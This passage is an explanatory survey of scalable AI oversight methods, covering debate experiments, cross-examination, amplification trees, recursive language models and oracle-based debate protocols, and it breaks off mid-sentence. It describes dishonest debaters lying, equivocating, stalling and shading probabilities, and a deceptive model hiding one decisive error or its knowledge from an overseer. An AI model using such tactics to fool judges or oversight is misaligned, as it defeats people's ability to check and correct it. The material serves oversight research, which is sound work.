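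Making the liar commit to a lie in advance stops it from adapting the lie to the pixels already revealed. Commitment also made the order of play matter less. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when moving second but only 67.4% when moving first. With commitment, it won 90.4% of the time when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

The lies that worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues blame the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, which kept an honest debater from refuting an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. The innocent company has the same problem, because its decisive evidence is also that something is missing.

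The experimenters decided which debater would be honest, so the results can show that honesty wins more often but not that trained systems would become honest. The debaters knew more than the judge but did not reason better, and their near-perfect play came from a search that nobody could run over sentences. The experiment compared debate only with showing the judge random pixels, not with showing six pixels picked by a single system.

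Irving and colleagues also built a website where people can play a similar game. The debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog and argue about it in ordinary language, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally.

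### Why debaters need to make claims

In the website game, people can make claims about the whole picture, while in the digit experiment the debaters can only reveal pixels and, at most, name a digit. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied debates like the digit experiment. In their mathematical model, debaters reveal one true fact per turn, and the judge updates correctly on each fact but doesn't consider why a debater chose it. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the truth wins, because either side can reveal all of them. If there is even one more relevant fact than each debater has turns, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

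In the example of the 300 licences, if Alice can only reveal facts, she has to show all 300 to prove her case, and Bob can show irrelevant pages until she runs out of turns. If she can also make claims, she can say that every shipment had a licence, and Bob then has to name one that didn't. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims like this, which debaters can be held to later, are critical to the success of debate.

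Claims matter even more when each piece of evidence only shifts the odds. Suppose the question is whether a director knew about the illegal shipments, and the judge starts with even odds. Thirty emails each multiply the odds that he knew by 1.5, and three others each divide them by 10. If the emails are independent, all 33 together give odds of $1.5^{30}/10^3$, or about 190 to 1 that he knew. But if each side may show only three emails, the judge arrives at $1.5^3/10^3$, or about 300 to 1 that he didn't. This happens even though both debaters play as well as they can and the judge correctly weighs what they show. Alice, who argues that he knew, could instead claim that there are 27 more emails like hers and let Bob challenge any of them.

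Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling. Bob might show an invoice that looks damning, which Alice needs three documents to explain. If Bob can find enough such invoices, Alice never gets to make her own case. As a simple warning sign of a debate gone wrong, Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes a lot when the debaters swap their order of play. By that test, the digit game looks much worse without commitment than with it.

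### Cross-examination

A debater can be vague about what their claims mean, which is a problem for the judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019. Many were about tricky physics questions that the debaters understood well and the judges didn't. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In the early free-form debates, even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour couldn't reliably find the right answer. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand a question, or answered with one of their own.

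The team then had the debaters pick one claim at a time and argue only about that, as in the theory. This made the ambiguity more obvious. In one debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so it displaces more water and the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone displaces more water after the air escapes, but no water spills because the total displaced by the ice and air together is unchanged. The dishonest debater meant the ice alone when the honest one attacked the claim about displacement, and switched to the ice and air together when the honest one attacked the claim about spilling. Explaining the trick to the judge took more text than the rules allowed.

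Barnes and colleagues' solution is a form of *cross-examination*. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from just after it made the statement, before it could know which part the honest debater would attack. Here the question would be whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says yes, the honest debater attacks one step of the argument, and if it says no, the honest debater attacks the other step. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge. The judge sees only the answers that a debater chooses to quote, so the rest of the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

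The copy should be easy to make when the debater is a language model. For human debaters, the team proposed working in pairs. One partner would leave the room early and later answer the question without knowing how the debate had continued. The team had not yet tried this.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to *NEXP*, the class of problems where a "yes" has a certificate that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. Such a certificate can be too long to write out in a debate, but a debater who might be asked about any part of it has to decide on all of it in advance. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination also seemed to help in practice, though they give examples and no success rates. They worry that it could make training unstable, because a dishonest debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own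 copies. When the opponent is also a copy of the same model, there may be no stable way to do both.

### How few bits the judge has to read

In the simplest kind of cross-examination, one debater writes everything down and the other points to one place in it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use this in *Debate is efficient with your time* to work out how much a judge has to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits the judge must read, counting the question and the transcript, in a debate that the honest side can always win.

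Their proof treats a computation as a *circuit*, a network of small units called gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one. For example, an AND gate produces 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The last gate gives the answer, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For a circuit with $s$ gates, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice, who says that the answer is "no", writes down the value of every gate.
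2. Bob, who says that the answer is "yes", writes down the number of one gate.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then three more bits: Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he chose the last gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true answer is "no", Alice writes down the correct values. Every gate follows from its inputs and the last one is 0, so Bob has nothing to point to. If the true answer is "yes" and Alice wrote 1 for the last gate, Bob points to that. If she wrote 0, at least one of her values is wrong. Bob goes through the circuit from the inputs towards the answer and stops at the first wrong value. Everything that feeds into this gate is correct, since it comes either from earlier gates or from the question itself, which the judge can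 look up. So the wrong value can't follow from its inputs, and the judge will see that. The honest side therefore always wins, and

$$\text{bits the judge reads} \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

For a circuit of a million gates, Bob's number takes 20 bits and the judge reads 23 in total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a debate that follows a path through the circuit from the answer back to the question. The debaters take turns choosing which input of the current gate to look at next. The judge reads every choice, plus one bit of the question at the end, so the number of bits is about the length of the path. That number is small for a shallow circuit, but if the million gates form one long chain, the judge may have to read about a million bits. If Alice instead writes everything down first, Bob can go directly to the error.

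Many questions in PSPACE probably have no circuit of manageable size, but they do have an ordinary debate of the 2018 kind, and the judge's procedure for deciding that debate is a manageable circuit. So Alice and Bob first hold the ordinary debate, without the judge reading any of it. Then Alice writes down the value of every gate when the judge's procedure is run on that debate, and Bob points to one gate. If the procedure has $m$ gates, the judge reads at most $\log_2 m + 3$ bits.

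Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive their main theorem from this. For a question of $n$ bits, a judge who reads some constant multiple of $\log n$ bits can decide exactly the problems in *PSPACE/poly*. The "/poly" means that the judge may also use a table of advice of manageable size that can depend on the length of the question but not on its content. The judge needs the table for the converse half of the proof. Someone who reads only $\ell$ bits, choosing each after seeing the previous one, could look in at most $2^\ell - 1$ different places. When $\ell$ is a constant multiple of $\log n$, a manageable table can therefore list where to look next in every case.

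The same count gives a lower bound on how much the judge must read. If the correct answer can depend on every one of the $n$ bits in the question, each bit must be one the judge might read. Otherwise two questions with different correct answers would lead to exactly the same game. So $2^\ell - 1$ must be at least $n$, and the judge has to read more than $\log_2 n$ bits, which means at least 20 for a question of a million bits. Letting the judge flip coins hardly helps, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits.

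Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for inputs of a million bits, verification takes "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. That is about the size of the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's procedure. If the procedure is a circuit of $n^2$ gates, a million-bit question gives a trillion gates and a bound of 43 bits. With $n^3$ gates the bound is 63 bits, which is still very little to read. The true figure may be lower, and nobody seems close to settling it. To prove that a particular problem in NP needs even $\log_2 n + 6$ bits, or 26 here, someone would have to show that it has no circuit smaller than $8n$ gates, and the best such result so far is about $5n$.

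Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that a judge who flips a few coins can decide everything in PSPACE while reading a constant number of bits of the debate, no matter how long the question is. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because they count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, not those read from the question. Drucker keeps the number of bits constant by making the debaters write in a redundant code, which would be unreadable for a person. Changing a few bits of the code can't turn a losing debate into a winning one, so a handful of random checks has a fair chance of finding something wrong.

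### What the bit count leaves out

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that the 2018 protocol assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the theorem about PSPACE/poly does too. This assumption matters less for the plain circuit of a million gates, where Alice and Bob can do their parts on a laptop. But to play the ordinary debate perfectly, they may need to search an exponentially large tree, and an honest debater with realistic computing limits can lose to a long argument whose error it cannot find.

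Alice also has to write the transcript, and storing it takes about 125 gigabytes for a trillion gates. She has to finish it before Bob chooses a gate, and she must not be able to change it afterwards, or she could fix any error he points to.

Both debaters must know every gate in the circuit that represents the judge's procedure, because Alice has to write it out and Bob has to check it. Nobody can write such a circuit for a lawyer's judgement. If the judge is a language model, its calculations could in principle be listed, but the debaters may not have access to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems the case where the judge is opaque and the case where human judgement is an oracle that the debaters can only query.

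The number of bits a person reads is also a poor measure of their effort. In the debate about a million gates, 20 of the 23 bits only give a gate's location. The equivalent in the company's records is "page 212, line 9", which takes a second to read. The other three bits are easy to judge because anyone can check an AND gate. But if line 9 reads that the director "was kept informed of developments in the region", a lawyer may need an afternoon and several other documents to decide whether he knew about the shipments.

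## How amplification builds an answer from parts, and which parts a human can check

In a debate, an opponent picks which path through the argument the judge reads. In amplification, copies of a model answer all the subquestions, and the person at the top combines the answers with no opponent to point out the weak ones.

### One round of training

Christiano and colleagues write $X$ for the model and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for a person $H$ who works with several copies of it. Applied to the company's records, their procedure goes like this:

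1. The person takes the question "Did the company break the export law?" and asks a subquestion, such as "Which shipments went abroad?" A copy of $X$ answers. The person asks a few more subquestions, which can depend on the answers so far, and then answers the original question.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to imitate the person from records of the subquestions they asked and the answers they gave.
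3. $H'$ takes the person's place and answers a large number of questions with the help of copies of $X$.
4. $X$ trains on those questions and answers, so that it learns to give in one step an answer that the team needed several steps to reach.

All four processes run at the same time, so the assistants keep improving. $H'$ saves a lot of human effort. In the 2018 puzzles, the hand-written algorithm that stood in for the person had to answer only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task. But using $H'$ also means that most of the training answers come from a team with no person in it.

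One of the puzzles shows how the rounds build on each other. The model sees a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and must work out where an item ends up after, for example, 32 applications of the rule. The algorithm splits this into two subquestions, which ask where the item ends up after 16 applications and where the resulting item ends up after another 16. Once the model can handle 16 applications, the team can handle 32, and the model can then learn to handle 32 from the team. A mistake in either half usually makes the final answer wrong. Christiano and colleagues report that the team was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below, and that the model was always less accurate than the team it imitated.

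### The tree that training aims at

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a compact definition. Let $\text{Amp}(M)$ be the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model $M$. The simplest kind of amplification trains $M$ to imitate $\text{Amp}(M)$, over and over. If the imitation were perfect, each round would give

$$M_{n+1} = \text{Amp}(M_n),$$

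and $M_n$ would answer like a tree of people $n$ levels deep, in which everyone can pass subquestions to the people below them.

Researchers call the idealised, unlimited version of this tree *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH". A person gets a question and a fixed amount of time, and may consult copies of themselves. Those copies get the same amount of time and may consult further copies. Nobody could run it, since even a tree with only six levels below the top contains 1,111,111 people if everyone asks ten subquestions.

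Christiano and colleagues point out that training discards the tree of subquestions, and that the model may learn to solve the problem in a completely different way. A regulator who asks the trained model about the export law therefore gets a "yes" with no supporting steps to inspect. To get a tree, someone has to run the procedure again, with models answering the subquestions at every level, and keep the record.

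### Two different checks

A person who has such a record can check whether an answer follows from its sub-answers, and whether the sub-answers are true.

To check whether an answer follows from its sub-answers, a person reads one question, its subquestions and all the answers, which may fit on a page. For example, if shipment 118 went abroad, needed a licence and had none, then the company broke the law. The person can do this check at any node, meaning any question in the tree together with its answer. They also have to notice missing subquestions. If nobody asked about software that the company sent abroad by email, a finding of innocence doesn't follow, even if every answer on the page is correct.

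For the second check, the person has to find out whether each sub-answer is true. To confirm that shipment 118 had no licence, they have to open that node and see how the model arrived at its answer, which repeats the first check one level down. They then have to check that node's sub-answers in the same way, and so on down to the company's records. Checking all the sub-answers means doing the first check at every node. At five minutes per node, one person would need about 46 working years to check the tree of 1,111,111 nodes.

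Some sub-answers are easy to test without opening their nodes. In another of the 2018 puzzles, the task is to find the shortest path between two points in a network, and one sub-question is which stop comes first. The algorithm tests whether the stop it gets back is next to the starting point, and returns a question mark if it isn't. This test rules out stops that can't come first, but it doesn't detect a neighboring stop that makes the path longer than necessary.

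### How errors add up

Suppose a tree has 200 nodes, and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

So only about 13% of such trees contain no errors, and the average tree contains two. For 90% of trees to contain no errors, each node could be wrong only about once in 1,900 times.

Some errors don't change the final answer. If the company sent out forty unlicensed shipments and the model overlooks one, the other thirty-nine still show that the company broke the law. Some rules for combining sub-answers give the right result despite a few mistakes, but under the rule "the company is innocent if every shipment had a licence", a single mistake can make the final answer wrong.

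One could also ask three copies each question and take the majority answer. If the copies err independently, this cuts the error rate per node from 1% to about 0.03% and leaves about 94% of trees error-free. But copies of the same model are likely to misread the same licence in the same way, and voting can't correct an error that most of the copies share.

Errors can also cause further errors. When a model reasons in one long stretch, it reads its own earlier mistakes and may build on them. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for the probability that step $t$ fails:

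$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1},$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the failure rate without earlier mistakes and $c$ measures how much they hurt. The paper doesn't fit these numbers to data. If both are 1%, the 200th step fails about 7% of the time, and the expected number of errors in 200 steps rises from two to more than six.

A tree can limit this kind of spread because each copy starts afresh. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), for example, the model solves each subproblem separately and passes only the answer back up. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) explains that mistakes in the discarded reasoning can't affect the rest of the tree, although a wrong answer still can. But whoever combines the answers can't see how the model reached them, so a wrong answer with absurd reasoning behind it looks the same as a right one.

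### Auditing a random sample

A person who can't check every node can check some at random. If a fraction $f$ of the nodes is wrong, and the person recognises a wrong node on sight, then checking $k$ of them finds at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If a person checks 60 nodes chosen at random, the chance of finding an error is about 95% if one node in 20 is wrong, 45% if one in 100 is wrong, and 0.6% if one in 10,000 is wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding an error, the person needs about $3/f$ checks, where $f$ is the fraction of nodes that are wrong.

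Random audits are therefore good at measuring how often a model makes mistakes but bad at finding a single error that makes the final answer wrong. If a tree has 10,000 nodes and a false answer depends on one of them, a person has to check 9,500 nodes to have a 95% chance of finding it. A deceptive model would be hardest to catch if it made only one error. An opponent in a debate could point to that error, though in some trees even an expert can't tell which node is wrong.

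People also make mistakes when they check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study reviews in which a person rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. They point out that each extra check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If an auditor wrongly objects to 2% of sound nodes, a flawless tree passes 60 checks only about 30% of the time. The auditor can recheck each objection, which takes extra time but far less than reading the whole tree.

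### Summaries of books nobody had to read

OpenAI tested a version of amplification on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. It also saw earlier summaries from the same level as context.

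The model trained on summaries that people wrote and on their choices of the better of two model summaries. People judged each model summary only against the text it summarized, which higher up the tree consisted of other summaries, so nobody had to read a whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each training example would otherwise have cost more than 50 times as much.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and more than 15% scored a 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got these scores too, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average.

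Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from step to step. One would expect this if people can check each step but nobody checks the whole.

One of their examples, a summary of a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, shows a worse problem. In the passage, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Someone who checks this summary against the passage may well approve it, and the summary one level up can repeat it accurately. Every check in the tree then passes even though the book summary is false. Local checks are enough to verify the book summary only if each passage contains everything needed to judge its own summary.

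Details can also disappear. Wu and colleagues imagine a novel in which resentment builds up through small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the summary of the book omits a main theme. This is the same problem as the forty emails about what the director knew. Keeping the tree helps with false statements, because a reader can trace an odd claim back to its passage, but it doesn't help in the same way with omissions, because there is no claim to trace.

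The experiment used a splitting method that works only for summaries, and its models are now very old. Newer models can read most novels in one go, so they would no longer get the passage about the dance wrong. A larger set of documents could still cause the same problem.

### Judges who each see one step

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people checking individual steps could decide if a particular claim was true, which the checkers in the book experiment weren't trying to do. The test used people in place of AI systems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a small tree of subclaims and quotations to support the claim, even if it was false. A second expert added quotations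 from the review as rebuttals.

Each judge saw just one step. Some saw the main claim and the subclaims, and had to say how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges, taken together, found every step likely to be valid. The results cover 49 trees, of which 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones:

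| What the judges saw | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 0 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 | 2 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 | 1 | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data, separately for each row, to let through few false claims. Three other rules for the full trees gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. In the terms used for proofs, the best rule looks quite sound but very incomplete, since it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The reviews were also only one page long, with about four steps per tree.

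The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Under one plausible rule, nine false claims were accepted, and in eight of those cases the judges hadn't noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. One of these eight claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. Ought proposed letting the second expert make claims, and Kovařík and Carey recommend the same for debate.

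Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats" but meant that they were immature adults, and the evidence for this was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. True claims failed for similar reasons. A reviewer may praise a film through a whole paragraph of description without any one sentence showing it. Ought expected deeper trees to help with such cases but hadn't tested any.

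Ought's judges had trouble with the first of the two checks, which a person can in principle do at any node. They often missed a bad step, but the formula for random audits assumes that the auditor recognises any wrong node they inspect.

### Models that call themselves

Since 2025, several systems have answered questions about very long inputs by splitting the inputs up at the time of use, without the training loop. The best known, from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), stores the input in a programming environment outside the model and gives the model only the input's length and opening. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends the pieces to other models or to further copies of the whole system, and combines the results. On questions that came with 1,000 documents, or 6 to 11 million tokens, the input was too long for GPT-5 alone, but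 GPT-5 answered 91% correctly when it used this system with one level of calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

Deeper trees didn't help every model. The table shows scores out of 100 on two tests in which nearly every line of the input matters. In OOLONG, a model must classify the entries in a long list, then count them or compare the counts. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all the pairs of entries that meet a condition.

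| Levels of calls | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's drop to its frequent coding mistakes, which spread to the lower levels when those write code too. But on the test with 1,000 documents, the model improved from 45% with one level to 69% with three. They also found that the first attempt at splitting the task greatly affects the final score, even though the systems often recover from a bad first split.

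Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the method with two other models and found that two levels of calls were never better than one. The evidence is thin, with 20 questions per condition and a single run, and many of the failures were answers in the wrong format. In a different kind of failure, DeepSeek v3.2 had to find the "magic numbers" hidden in a text and, with two levels of calls, replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. These had nothing to do with the text, but a judge who sees only the answer might find it impressive.

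Another design, from Mitra and Ulukus (2026) in *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning*, makes the work easier to correct by running the same model several times, each from a fresh start. Each run gets the original problem and can inspect and correct the notes from earlier runs.

For a human checker, the code is the most useful part of these systems. It records exactly how the model split the question and combined the answers, so a programmer can see whether it went through all 300 shipments or stopped at 250. That covers much of the first check, but the second is no easier, because the code may call other models thousands of times. The scores above are for final answers, so an auditor can't tell from them how many of those calls went wrong.

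### An overseer that knows what the model knows

The person at the top can't confirm all the sub-answers, so the hope behind amplification is that the whole team can oversee the model. *An overview of 11 proposals* includes a version in which the team, $\text{Amp}(M)$, inspects the model, $M$, whenever the model changes. A team of copies should be more capable than one copy, but that may not be enough to oversee the model. Suppose a model has to write an original story and instead copies one from an obscure book. The model knows which book it used, but a more capable overseer that doesn't know would have to search every book, and may end up rewarding the plagiarism.

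Christiano calls this the problem of *informed oversight*. He proposed a requirement that would solve it, called *ascription universality*, under which the overseer must know whatever the system it oversees knows. No overseer can meet this requirement for every possible system, because there could always be a more complex one. So Christiano asks for a family of overseers, each matched to a particular system and only somewhat more powerful than it.

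The argument for why this would help is short. Let $U(a)$ be how good an action $a$ really is. During training, the overseer $A$ rewards the action according to its own estimate:

$$r(a) = \mathbb{E}_A[U(a)].$$

If the model chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$ because $a_1$ has the higher reward, then the overseer expects $a_1$ to be better. If we trust the overseer's estimates more than our own or the model's, we should expect that too. The model may have information showing that a licence is forged, but the overseer also has that information and has taken it into account.

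This would give us good reason to trust the choices a model makes in training without reading the tree, but it wouldn't prove that any particular choice is right. It also doesn't cover the model's behavior after training. For example, a model might behave well until its input contains the prime factors of a huge number that nobody has yet factored. An overseer with all of the model's current information could still fail to foresee this, because the model may not have computed in advance what it will do with that input.

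Christiano's attempt at a formal definition compares two sets of beliefs from the point of view of an outside observer, such as us. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for our expectations, $\mathbb{E}_A$ for the overseer's and $\mathbb{E}_C$ for those of the system. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the system's if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_A[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_A, \mathbb{E}_C)\big]$$

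for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever we learn about what the two believe, our best guess is what we expect the overseer to say. If the overseer thinks a licence is genuine with probability 70% and the system says 20%, we should answer 70%. If the system's figure would pull us down to 50%, we must think it knows something that the overseer doesn't.

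We can't require the overseer to be more accurate about everything, because learning a true fact can make even a well-informed overseer's estimates of some things worse. For example, an investigator who learns that the director signed a compliance form may become less suspicious of him, even though the director knew about the shipments.

Christiano presented his definition as preliminary, and nobody has turned it into one that researchers generally accept. One obstacle is specifying what a system believes. Asking the system isn't enough, because it may hide what it knows. Christiano therefore requires the overseer to dominate the beliefs that any "reasonable" method, such as examining the system's code and memory, would ascribe to it. A method is unreasonable if it does the hard work of finding the answer itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't believe Fermat's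 Last Theorem just because it says "yes" when asked about it. Christiano calls this the most informal step in his account. Critics add that behaviour alone can't settle what an imperfectly rational system believes, so the answer depends partly on the method chosen.

Whether an overseer meets the definition also depends on who is judging it. If we have just thought of a random number, we won't defer to the overseer about that number unless the overseer knows it too. A company's engineers may therefore consider an overseer universal while its users, who know other things, do not. Because the definition is about whom we trust, an overseer that convinces us with bad arguments could also satisfy it.

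Even with a better definition, someone would have to show that a tree of people and models meets it. That depends on whether people can break down and follow any reasoning a model might use. If a model detects forged licences from patterns that nobody can put into words, the tree may have no subquestion whose answer reveals what the model has learned.

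## Replacing most human judgements with predictions that can be challenged

Even when people can judge any single step of an argument, there may be far more steps than anyone will pay them to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher asks a language model to review the existing studies by following a plan. The model has to search the literature, throw out any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. It then has to combine the results using a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies, and look for the causes of those differences.

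Software can do the statistics, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement. Suppose the search finds 2,000 papers and each raises three such questions. At ten minutes per question, an expert would need 1,000 hours to answer them all. A model that has learned a lot about human judgement could instead predict the expert's answers to all 6,000 questions. But the researcher has no particular reason to trust the predictions, and checking them all would take the expert the same 1,000 hours.

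Even if most of the predictions are right, the few wrong ones may decide the outcome. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of Robert Moses, who drafted laws for New York State. He never held elected office, but he gained enormous power through a few key phrases whose effect the legislators didn't understand. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that a drafter like Moses needs an equally skilled opponent.

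### One question for one person

The debate about gates (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) works only if both debaters can write out the judge's procedure. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analysed debates about human judgements that nobody can write out. It models human judgement as an oracle $\mathcal{O}$, a black box that answers "yes" or "no" to any question in a single step.

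The judge consults this *human-judgement oracle* by asking a real person, while a debater predicts what a person would say, which takes no human time. The debater may then lie about the prediction.

Write $M$ for the plan, including its questions to the oracle, and $T$ for the number of steps it takes to carry out. Alice claims that the plan leads to the answer "yes", and Bob disputes this. The debate goes like this:

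1. Alice writes out every step of the plan, with her prediction of the human answer wherever the plan calls for a judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, either because Alice didn't follow the plan or because she mispredicted a human answer.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

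For example, Alice leaves out study 412 because she predicts that an expert would find a clear flaw in its control group. Bob challenges that prediction, so an expert checks the control group. Nobody has to check the other 5,999 predictions.

This works for the same reason as the gate debate, which is that Bob can find a wrong step in a false record by working through the plan himself, while a true record has no wrong step for him to point to. Cross-examination again makes Alice commit to the whole record before Bob chooses where to look.

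Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this debate the honest side always wins, with these costs:

$$\text{honest debater's time} = O(T \log T), \qquad \text{judge's time} = O(l \log T), \qquad \text{human answers} \le 1.$$

Here $l$ is the length of a question to the oracle, and $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of". The honest debater does little more than carry out the plan once, and the factor $\log T$ comes from keeping track of positions in the record. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have little work to do.

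The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power. In this setting, lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues could only propose as an empirical claim in 2018.

If the researcher doesn't start with a plan, Alice can propose one and justify each part. The debate then covers both whether her justification is sound and whether she carried out the plan correctly. The bound on her work assumes that she already has a good plan, so it doesn't include the time she needs to find one.

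Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for training. During training, people answer the disputed questions, so each debate needs one human answer, however long Alice's record is. After training, the models still debate each new problem, but without people, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Someone who needs more assurance about an answer could ask an expert to settle Bob's objection, as in training.

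Under the theorem, an answer is correct if the plan would lead to it with real human answers at every step. If experts routinely overlook a flaw, an honest Alice has to predict that they will overlook it, and Bob can't win by pointing it out. In slides about the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem for future work and warn that debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also lists it as an open problem for a newer kind of debate.

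### When people disagree

Because experts won't agree about every study, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers are random, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. For example, 75% of experts might see a clear flaw in study 412 and 25% might not.

The three-step debate no longer works, because an expert might now answer either "flaw" or "no flaw". Alice could pick whichever suits her for each of the 2,000 studies, and Bob could not point to a wrong step. This is the problem of the thousand coin tosses that all come up heads, which the 2018 paper left open.

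The solution is to make Alice state probabilities, and to prevent her from choosing the answers. At each step of the plan:

1. Alice states the probability $\hat{p}$ that the next entry is a "yes", given the earlier entries it depends on.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part.
3. Alice writes "yes" if the result is at most $\hat{p}$, and "no" otherwise.
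4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that $\hat{p}$ is wrong.

Suppose Alice gives a probability of 0.75 that an expert would see a clear flaw. The random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, which add up to 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so Alice has to write "yes". If either debater draws their number fairly, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other debater does. This requires the two numbers to be independent, so they come from separate copies that can't see each other's choice.

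If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people the disputed question. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to her $\hat{p}$. If Bob never stops it, the last entry in the record decides the debate.

Alice can still shade the truth. She might say 75.1% where the true figure is 75%, and do the same at every step, always in her favour. Each lie is too small for the judge to detect, but over thousands of steps they could change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to plans that satisfy a *Lipschitz condition*. For any other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$, and whatever material $x$ the plan works on,

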